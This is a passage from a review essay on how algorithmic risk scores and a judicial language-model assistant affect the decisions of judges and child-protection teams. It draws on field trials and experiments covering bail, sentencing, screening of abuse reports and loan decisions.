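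Ho also argues that following the tool reduces crime. When judges followed its recommendation of an alternative to incarceration, about 14% of offenders committed new crimes, compared with about 26% when judges rejected the recommendation and chose incarceration. This is weak evidence, because judges may have incarcerated people they had good reason to worry about, who would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac avoid this problem by comparing offenders at the cutoff, and they found instead that incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

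### The same court with and without the score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of the PSA, the nine-factor bail tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every arrested person, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age they were based on. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

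The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how many decisions of each kind there were in the 1,891 cases, and the percentages below come from those counts.

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
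| Judge required cash when the PSA recommended cash | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge required cash when the PSA recommended a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge required cash, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges would have agreed with most of the PSA's recommendations without seeing them. The 70% agreement rate that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give for judges who received the PSA is actually the rate in cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The PSA therefore changed about one decision in eighteen, or somewhat more if it also led judges to decide against its advice in some cases where they would otherwise have agreed.

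The bottom row shows why Imai and colleagues found little overall effect. With the tool, more of the people it rated as risky had to pay and fewer of the others did, so the overall share who had to pay barely changed.

The change left the judge's error rates largely unchanged. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have done worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. Imai and colleagues conclude that the tool's advice may be too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new offences very serious. A judge who resisted that advice may have been applying a different threshold for how much risk justifies cash bail, even without thinking of it that way.

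Although the PSA takes no account of sex, seeing it also seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men it rated as risky. Imai and colleagues treat this finding as only suggestive. If the effect is real, the judge was considering something the tool leaves out, but the data can't show whether that was a legitimate reason, such as children at home, or a stereotype.

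The trial may understate the PSA's influence. The court used it in about half of its cases, and a judge who has read hundreds of printouts might start to think in terms of the nine factors even in cases without one.

### Which overrides improve the outcome

A judge who overrides a risk tool may be forecasting better than the tool, forecasting worse, or applying a different view of how much risk is acceptable. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to separate forecasting skill from views on acceptable risk. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a local tool recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

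Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. The researchers ask what would have happened if she had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, her overrides did harm, because she could have jailed the same number of people with less misconduct. A judge who prefers to release more people than the tool recommends, but otherwise follows its ranking, would do as well as the tool by this measure.

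Nobody can observe how a jailed person would have behaved after release. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone with a given score. The behavior of the people those judges released gives a good estimate of how jailed people with the same score would have behaved.

By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to pick their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably made better use of information the tool didn't have.

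In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford. They were also more likely to set conditions such as treatment or counselling, which suggests that they looked for options besides release and jail. The weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges also became much more likely to detain other people with low scores. No principle about safety or liberty would justify that, since the earlier case changed nothing about the later defendants.

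These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool. But the studies covered different tools and courts, and they also used different tests. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA's recommendations as they stood, so a harsh threshold made the tool look worse. Angelova and colleagues compared judge and tool at the same release rate, so the tool's threshold didn't affect the result. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges do and still give worse recommendations because its threshold is badly set.

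Angelova and colleagues point out that their method suits bail because bail law gives judges a single aim. At sentencing, a judge who shows mercy to a nineteen-year-old may be accepting a higher risk on purpose, and the method would count this as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that some bail judges do the same, regardless of the law. But the results were similar across age groups, so mercy for the young doesn't explain why so many judges did badly.

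The procedure gave judges little opportunity to deliberate. Judges in this city usually decided from the written report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions.

### Cover for leniency in Kentucky

Judges may also use a recommendation for purposes unrelated to forecasting. Kentucky's judges used to make bail decisions by telephone after a court officer described the case. The officer could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but didn't have to. In June 2011, a new law told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The law also made officers mention the risk level every time, though they calculated it as before, so Albright had to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

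Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the cases in which they were not reduces the law's apparent effect on lenient decisions from about 50% to the 30 to 40% attributed to the recommendation alone. As a second check, Albright examined people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these people were low-risk, so a risk level would have given judges no new information, but lenient decisions in this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

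Following the law's recommendations would have meant releasing far more defendants without money bail. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. The legislature set the limit at a score below 14, while a limit below 4 would have kept the number of lenient decisions the same. Judges could override the recommendation with only a few words on the telephone, such as "flight risk".

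Albright considers whether recommendations only convey information or let judges share the blame for mistakes. The judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation should have had no effect if it only conveyed information. But lenient decisions increased for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, as expected if recommendations let judges share the blame.

The result is stronger evidence against the first explanation than for the second. Judges may have thought that elected lawmakers had the right to set the balance between liberty and safety, in which case they were deferring to the legislature rather than protecting themselves. Some may have found it easier to agree with the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. The evidence that judges wanted protection from blame is mostly anecdotal, such as reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing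 people only because the law forced them to. A later summary of Albright's study says more cautiously that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

If judges did want protection from blame, the recommendation may have improved their reasoning. A judge who believes a defendant should go home but jails him for fear of bad press is letting her career affect a decision in which it has no place. Without that fear, she can weigh public safety against the defendant's liberty. But the benefit was uneven. According to slides on an earlier version of the study, Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

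### How judges describe using scores

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Most of the judges had some doubt about the scores but still used them when it suited the case.

Some of what the judges described is plainly deliberation. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia refused to follow a high score for a 62-year-old man caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long record of old offenses. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine. She told the court that the charge outweighed the score. Other judges worried that the tools counted unemployment or the lack of a diploma against people who were not dangerous.

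Judge Brown's use of the score depended on how much time he had. He said that when he saw a high score, he looked for the reason behind it to see whether he agreed. He also said that the score was most useful when he had just rushed into court and had no time to read the file. The same judge may therefore examine a recommendation when he has time and rely on it when he doesn't, and a study that averages over his cases would miss the difference.

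Many judges also used scores in public to justify decisions. Hearings often opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the court. Judges cited a score when it supported what they wanted to do. Otherwise, they said they were ruling "despite" the score and briefly assessed the case in moral terms. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. Judges had reason to justify those decisions this way, because a released defendant who commits a crime can end up in the newspaper, while nobody hears about one who was jailed for no good reason.

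The interviews don't all fit that conclusion. Judge Hall said that he sometimes cited a score to justify releasing a man whose victim wanted him locked up. In both the harsh and lenient examples, the judge seems to have reached the decision first. Vallor and Danaher fear a different failure. Here the judge still weighs the competing aims but doesn't give the real reasons in court, so a defendant who disputes the score doesn't address what decided his case.

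Judges who defer to a risk score without thinking are unlikely to notice it, and even less likely to tell a researcher. Interviews are therefore better evidence that judges sometimes deliberate than of how often they do.

### Does following advice reduce blame?

Experiments give judges little reason to expect an algorithm's recommendation to protect them from blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans to read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or jail.

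Readers blamed the judge more when an algorithm had recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone, by 9% of the scale. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. Blame for the judge also rose by about 6% of the scale when the judge overrode a recommendation of jail. Both effects were small, and neither appeared in a further sample. There was some evidence that readers blamed a judge more if they thought that agreeing with the algorithm meant giving up the duty to judge.

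Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, got a different result in an experiment with real money. People first chose to act selfishly or generously, some of them after reading advice from a person or an AI. Evaluators could then give up some of their own money to punish them. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, those who had been advised to be selfish were punished less harshly, and those who had ignored advice to be generous were punished more harshly. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, but evaluators held selfish people more responsible for following an AI than for following a person.

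So bad advice can at least partly excuse someone, and AI advice does so about as much as human advice. The excuse may fail for judges because judging is their job, whereas nobody had appointed the people in the money experiment to decide anything. The two studies also measured different things, since survey respondents gave up nothing by blaming a fictional judge.

The blame a judge expects influences her decisions. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. This may explain why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia fell after the state introduced a separate risk tool for them, even though the tool could only authorise longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured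 in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A judge with a settled view of how much risk justifies jail would apply it both before and after an election. The extra agreement came from neither the defendant's case nor trust in the tool.

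### How modest the effects are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The first claim is right about totals, since incarceration in Virginia and cash bail in Dane County hardly changed. It is less true of people whose scores fall near a threshold. Kentucky's recommendation had a large effect on marginal cases, and in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

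The second claim has good but limited support. Judges often override the tool, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have made better forecasts if they had overridden it less. In Virginia, the tool's influence appeared to decline over the years. Esthappan cites an evaluation that found a similar decline in Kentucky, where judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell as officials lost interest. If judges were losing the ability to judge for themselves, they would presumably rely on the tool more over time.

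But unlike Skitka's cockpit study, none of these studies tested whether people notice when the machine is plainly wrong. If a clerk enters another man's convictions, the judge may or may not catch the error, and we can't tell which from override rates. A judge can also rely too little on a tool's forecasts and too much on its threshold. She might reject good recommendations because of an out-of-state address, and accept the county's threshold without question in all her other cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature exhaustively, almost all of their evidence is American, and they call for studies that follow judges for longer.

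A high override rate doesn't prove that judges are deliberating either. Virginia's judges overrode the tool to treat young offenders more leniently and also, it seems, to punish black offenders more harshly. Written reasons would help distinguish principled overrides from prejudiced ones, but only if judges had to give more detail than a two-word explanation over the telephone.

### Judges and language models

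A judge who sees a risk score still has to find the reasons for her decision. A language model can supply the reasons too, in prose she could paste into a ruling. She may be less likely to notice a gap in an argument she didn't have to write.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest study of judges using such a model, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those with the general course. In districts with a typical share of such trained judges, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

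The judges mostly asked for help with legal concepts and drafting. Specific training moved them towards tasks like improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to catch. *Courts of Tomorrow* describes the text tasks as more likely to preserve the judge's own role, and *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that training reduced inappropriate delegation to the assistant. Encouragingly, this suggests that judges can learn which parts of the work to keep. But the trial measured speed, appeals and writing quality, and did not test whether advice on the outcome of a case changes what judges decide. A well-written judgment may also attract fewer appeals even if the judge gave the result little thought.

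Other studies have tested models in the judge's place. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were influenced by whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which is legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, much as law students had. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeats the exercise with GPT-5 and a different case, in which human judges had paid little attention to the law but weren't swayed by sympathy either. In bail cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a language model made decisions less accurate.

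GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models, and none of these experiments shows what happens when a judge reads a model's answer before giving her own. A model that sticks closely to precedent might stop a judge from favouring a defendant she likes. It might also lead her to withhold leniency that the law allows, such as for a robber who returned the phone. Testing these effects would require a trial like Dane County's, in which judges see a model's proposed ruling and reasons in half of their cases and decide the other half alone.

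## Does a risk score change what people value or only what they predict?

A judge who jails more people after her court adopts a risk score may have learned that some defendants are more dangerous than she thought, or she may have started to care more about danger. If she learns that a man's risk is 35% and not 20%, her view of how much risk justifies jail stays the same. If she starts to care more about danger, that threshold falls. When it falls from 30% to 25%, she also detains everyone whose risk lies between those figures, although nothing about them has changed. By the formula p > L/H, where p is the risk, L the harm of a detention and H the harm of a new offence, she now treats a new offence as four times as bad as a detention, up from 3.3 times. If the same thing happened to judges across a state, bail policy would change without a vote in the legislature.

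### Experiments that recorded only decisions

In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Starr (2014) asked 83 law students to sentence two fictional thieves. Robert, a married jewellery executive, had stolen $100,000 worth of jewels from his company's stores and replaced them with fakes. William, who was 21, unemployed and alcoholic, had grabbed jewels of the same value from an open display case. William's crime was impulsive, so a student who cared most about what each man deserved might punish Robert more, while one who cared most about preventing future crime would probably punish William more. All the students read these facts, but 40 also read that a risk tool rated Robert low risk and William moderate-to-high.

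Among the 43 students who did not get the ratings, 17 gave Robert the longer sentence and 13 gave it to William. Among the 40 who did, 8 gave it to Robert and 23 to William. Starr concludes that the ratings led at least some students to put more emphasis on preventing reoffending. But the students may only have learned from the ratings that William was riskier than they had thought. Starr recorded the students' sentences but not their estimates of risk, so the results fit both explanations.

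In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) ran a similar experiment with 340 real judges. Each judge read one version of a drug case, with a fairly poor or fairly affluent defendant and with or without risk information. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probability that judges chose jail or prison over probation.

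| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Poverty, like youth, may partly excuse a crime, but it may also suggest that the person will commit another. Skeem and colleagues think that the risk information led judges to stop treating poverty as an excuse and start treating it as a danger sign. But they also suggest that judges may have taken the same rating to mean a higher risk for the poorer man, which would be a change in the judges' estimates of risk.

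The results do count against the simplest version of that explanation. Judges who accepted the rating would have seen the two men as equally risky, so poverty could have mattered only as an excuse, and the poorer man should have kept his advantage. The effect is probably smaller in real courts, because Skeem and colleagues chose a borderline case that gave judges a lot of discretion.

### Separating the estimate from the weight

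*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) divides a decision into two stages. A person first estimates the risk from the facts of the case, then weighs that estimate against other aims, such as the defendant's liberty, to decide what to do. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score affects only the estimate. To test this, researchers have to compare the decisions of people who see a score with those of people who don't, at the same level of perceived risk.

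Green and Chen divided 2,140 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, into separate groups so that no one gave both a risk estimate and a decision. Asking for an estimate would have made everyone think about risk, whether or not they saw a score. About half the participants considered bail cases. The others considered applications for government home-improvement loans, where the risk of default conflicts with the aim of helping people on low incomes.

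In each setting, about half the participants saw a score giving the percentage risk, rounded to the nearest ten, with no recommendation. About three quarters made yes-or-no decisions on 30 cases, and the rest estimated the risk in 40. Green and Chen then used the average estimate for each case as the risk that deciders perceived. If estimators who saw the score put a defendant's risk at 30% on average, Green and Chen assumed that deciders who saw the score also perceived a 30% risk.

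For the bail cases, they fitted these two equations, in which r is perceived risk in tens of percentage points (so 30% is 3):

without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r

with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87r

If the score changed only people's estimates, the two equations would be the same. The table shows what the equations imply, along with the results for loans.

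| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In bail cases, the risk score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk. They were more lenient when perceived risk was below about 42% and harsher when it was above. In loan cases, they were more likely to refuse the loan at every level of risk.

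Only the loan result resembles the case of the judge whose threshold drops from 30% to 25%. Without the score, participants became more likely to refuse a loan than to grant it when they perceived the risk as above about 69%. That threshold fell to about 53% with the score. By the threshold formula, they went from treating a default as about 1.4 times as bad as a refusal to about 1.9 times as bad. The threshold for bail hardly changed, from about 46% to 45%.

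### The size of the effects

Green and Chen simulated the effect of these shifts on decisions about more than 4,000 defendants and a similar number of loan applicants. They compared the full effect of the score with a hypothetical case in which it changed only people's estimates. The shift in bail decisions widened the gap in detention rates between black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. The shift in loan decisions raised the refusal rate from 14.9% to 23.2%.

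Green and Chen report these changes as 1.9% and 8.3%, but both figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the racial gap grew by about a third, and refusals grew by more than half.

The bail shift reduced detention for both groups, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for black defendants. The gap widened because participants saw black defendants as riskier on average, so fewer of them benefited from the greater leniency at low risk. In the loan decisions, participants without any score would have refused 22.2% of applicants, so the score raised the refusal rate by only one point. Most of the 8.3 points is a reduction in refusals that better estimates should have produced but didn't.

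Participants did not seem to notice any change. Afterwards, Green and Chen asked them to divide 100 points among the aims a judge or loan officer should consider. In the bail setting, those who had seen the score gave an average of 29.9 points to keeping dangerous people off the streets and 26.7 to freedom. Those who had not seen it gave 30.9 and 25.8, and none of the differences was significant. Participants who had seen a score also expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. A judge affected in this way could sincerely tell a defendant that the score had not changed her priorities.

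### Did the participants' values change?

The bail result could also have occurred without any change in participants' values. Without a score, people's guesses about a defendant's risk might vary widely around an average of 60%, and anyone who guesses 30% will probably release him. If a score brings most guesses close to 60%, more people will detain him. Decisions would then follow average perceived risk more closely, even though nobody had changed how much risk they would accept before detaining someone.

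Green and Chen consider a related possibility, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They reject it because participants did not report more confidence, and because confidence can't easily explain why participants refused even the safest loan applicants more often. But people's guesses can become more alike without anyone feeling more confident, so this argument doesn't settle how to explain the bail result.

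In the loan setting, the score lowered the average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the refusal rate barely changed. Green and Chen infer that deciders became more averse to risk. The deciders may instead have paid less attention to the score than the people estimating risk did, because only the estimators could earn a bonus for accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that even professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. If the deciders did the same, their estimates of risk hardly changed, and they applied the same values as before.

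Green and Chen answer that nearly half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell became more likely to be refused. They find it implausible that one score would lower some people's estimates and raise other people's. However, only about 40 participants decided on each applicant with the score and about 40 without it. With groups that small, chance alone would make many refusal rates rise and others fall. Applicants whose estimated risk fell further did tend to do better, so participants responded to the score to some extent.

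The experiment shows convincingly that a score can improve predictions without improving decisions as much, but it is weaker evidence that the score changed how much people cared about risk.

### Evidence from professionals

No published study appears to repeat this design with judges or loan officers. Green and Chen argue that lay people are a reasonable guide to how experts would respond, because judges show many of the same biases and some studies find that reminders of risk affect financial professionals too. They also accept that experts may respond differently because of their training and sense of professional identity. Virginia's judges, for example, continued to be lenient with young defendants whom the state's tool rated as risky.

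Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, come closer than Starr or Skeem and colleagues to observing both stages. They asked 139 judges about a teenager who had admitted theft. The file described him as having many risk factors or few, and some versions added a matching rating from a risk tool. The rating did not significantly change whether judges expected him to be a lifelong criminal, whether they thought he deserved a harsher penalty than his peers, or where they would send him. When he had many risk factors, 56% of judges who saw the rating recommended custody or a residential placement, compared with 49% of those who didn't.

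The rating may have affected treatment more than punishment. Of the judges who saw it, 96% recommended an intensive programme for the high-risk teenager, compared with 79% of those who didn't, although the test of the tool's effect fell just short of statistical significance. These results are mildly reassuring, but fewer than one in ten of the invited judges responded, and only 28 judges saw the high-risk teenager with a rating. The rating also added little to the description.

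Decisions alone can also give a false picture of what judges value. If Kentucky's judges became more lenient because the new recommendations protected them from blame, as Albright suggests, their values may not have changed. But someone who inferred their values from their decisions would think they had come to care more about liberty.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a general theory of this effect. In its model, people treat a recommendation as the default and prefer not to depart from it, so they follow it more than its information justifies. Withholding some recommendations can then improve decisions. Albright also cites a study of sentencing guidelines in which calculation errors raised or lowered the recommended sentence, and judges' sentences moved in the same direction. These findings concern recommendations, but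 Green and Chen's participants saw only a prediction and had no career to protect.

### Correction or distortion

Even if a score makes people give more weight to risk, they may have given it too little before. Starr suggests that many judges discount the risk of reoffending because they know how hard it is to predict. If a judge guesses that a man's risk is 60%, but her guesses are often wrong, she is right to treat him as closer to average, and to respond more strongly once she has a more reliable estimate. Some supporters of risk scores openly hope that judges will concentrate more on preventing reoffending.

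The bail results fit this reply fairly well. In Green and Chen's simulation, the shift reduced detentions overall, including detentions of people who would have caused no trouble. The loan results are harder to defend, because the shift led to more refusals of applicants who would have repaid. Even leaving aside the aim of helping poorer applicants, the shift made loan decisions less accurate.

To tell whether a risk score corrects or distorts judges' decisions, researchers need to know what the judges value without seeing one. They could ask judges in advance how many detentions are as bad as one new offence, then check the answers against their decisions in cases where the file states the risk as a known fact. A judge who consistently answers four should detain people whose risk is above 25%. If she had been releasing people with risks of up to 30%, a score that moved her threshold to 25%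 would have corrected her. The same change would have distorted her judgment if her considered answer was 3.3, which implies a threshold of about 30%.

Another test is to show a judge a score that matches the estimate she has just made. She would learn almost nothing about the defendant, so a change in her decision would suggest that the score had drawn her attention to risk. Researchers could then display something else she already knew just as prominently, such as how many weeks he would spend in jail. If she changed her mind again, she was probably responding more to the prominence of the figures than to their content.

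A judge's own values aren't always the right standard. If the legislature has set a ratio of four to one, a score that moves her towards it helps her apply the law, even if she would have preferred 3.3 to one. But Kentucky's legislature never told judges how bad an offence is compared with a detention, and most legislatures leave that judgment implicit too. Green and Chen want governments to test tools on lay people and then on professionals before adopting them, because a court that finds such a shift in its own records will already have applied it to many defendants.

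## How much discussion survives in child-protection teams and military targeting

The people in Green and Chen's experiment decided alone, as most judges do. Child-protection workers in many American counties decide in teams, so researchers can listen to them reason. When someone reports that a child may be abused or neglected, the team decides whether to send an investigator. Not sending one may leave a child in danger, but an investigation may frighten and stigmatise a family that has done nothing wrong. Lives also depend on military targeting decisions, but armies have adopted AI there largely to decide faster.

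### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which covered 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20, which predicted the child's chance of being removed from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a chance under 5%, and a score of 20 meant 35%. The tool uses 460 items about the family's past, mostly its contact with child welfare and public benefits, and does not use the new report.

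Teams read the family's history and the report, discussed them and reached a provisional view before looking up the score. Buçinca and colleagues tested the same order with pictures of meals. A case took 12 minutes on average, though some took 1 minute and others 40. Teams spent most of that time reading, and their discussion before seeing the score averaged under 3 minutes.

When the score matched their view, caseworkers said it "sounds about right" and moved on to the next family. Middling scores frustrated them. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant.

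When the score contradicted the teams, they usually looked for the fault in the tool. One team decided not to investigate a report of neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that nothing suggested the boy was malnourished, that he had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and that he had eventually got home from school.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both times towards investigating. In the first, the team had decided to take no action on an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, although according to the report abuse couldn't be ruled out. In the second, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker became uncomfortable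 with that decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. The rate of reversals among teams that had a score is higher than 2 in 207, because many of the teams had none.

### Explaining a score away

Teams can have good reasons to dismiss a score. They were right that the tool ignored the new report. In four cases they decided against an investigation because the family already had a social worker or a parent was seeing a counsellor. A colleague could dispute these reasons, and they would apply equally to any other family in the same position.

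But the teams never questioned a score that agreed with them. The tool doesn't take the new report into account, and if that is a reason to discount a score of 19, it is equally a reason not to be reassured by a 2. By raising the objection only when they disagreed with the score, the teams were defending their decisions rather than testing them.

Some explanations were also guesses, and at least one was wrong. A caseworker supposed that a family would have scored 1 without its criminal record, but the tool doesn't use criminal records. Teams even made a game of guessing the score. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8, someone else said 15, and the caseworker stuck with 8 after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad". *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a similar game among call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who played it to work out how their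 agency's tool behaved. The agency had told them little about it. Such games may teach people when to distrust a tool, but they take time that could be spent on the child.

The Douglas County teams deliberated mostly before they saw the score, and they tended not to reconsider afterward. The moral part of their discussion was about how bad a home has to be before the state steps in. One caseworker said that regular drinking by a parent wasn't enough, but that driving the child while drunk would be different. The screen also showed the removal rate at each score, so a team could have agreed on a threshold for investigating, but none of them discussed one.

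The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful. The researchers also made the recordings soon after the tool was introduced, when staff still regarded it as experimental.

### When the score comes before the discussion

Counting reversals misses any influence a score has on people who haven't yet made up their minds. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) ran the randomised trial that produced the recordings. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, but their handling of low-risk cases didn't change in the same way. Discussions also became slightly shorter. The trial could not establish whether children were better off, partly because the pandemic disrupted it and partly because a family reported twice could switch groups.

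Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided the second problem in a trial with 4,681 children in another Colorado county. Each family stayed in its group for the whole trial. Teams of about five heard the report read aloud, checked the score if they had one, and then held their main discussion, which lasted until they all agreed.

Teams with the score investigated no more families than the others did, and they did not favour children with high scores. Yet hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams could see the score. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit, used to indicate harm, also fell, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

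The discussions took as long as before, but their content changed. Notes from teams with the score were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and they used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the score did not have to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The benefits came almost entirely from complex cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in the notes.

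This is the best evidence so far against the fear, which van Domselaar and Banks raised about judges, that seeing a number narrows what people notice. It is indirect, because word counts in the notes are only a rough guide to what five people talked about. The increase in mentions of family structure could also be due to chance.

In their trial, Grimon and Mills found almost no association between scores and decisions, whether or not teams could see the score, even though the score does seem to have made a difference. This also weakens an argument from Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues found no association and took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed anyone's mind.

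A third team-based study, Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), found weaker effects. It examined a large western county where a technical fault let only morning teams see the score. Those teams investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more cases to a less intrusive assessment, but the effects were small, varied with the statistical method and faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the tools in both Colorado trials, so independent replication would be welcome.

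### Allegheny County's default

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a 1-to-20 risk score since August 2016. One screener reviews each report and makes a recommendation, which a supervisor approves or rejects. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default unless the supervisor overrides it, so for those families the tool makes a recommendation as well as a prediction.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. Reports about Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among the high-risk cases where the default applies. The default may have done this by changing what a supervisor had to justify, as Kentucky's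 recommendations may have done for judges. But caseworkers in Douglas County took high scores most seriously, so the prediction alone might have had some of the same effect.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. Stapleton and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone. Both findings could be true if the workers and the tool each corrected some of the other's errors.

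A technical fault in Allegheny County's tool made it possible to test whether officials notice when a score is wrong, which the research on judges has not done. For a time the tool displayed some incorrect scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow it in those cases. Unlike most of Skitka's students, they seem to have kept checking. They had also read the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had plenty to check the score against.

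*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. If experience explains the difference, the scores will have more influence as senior workers leave.

### Cadets whose adviser changed its advice

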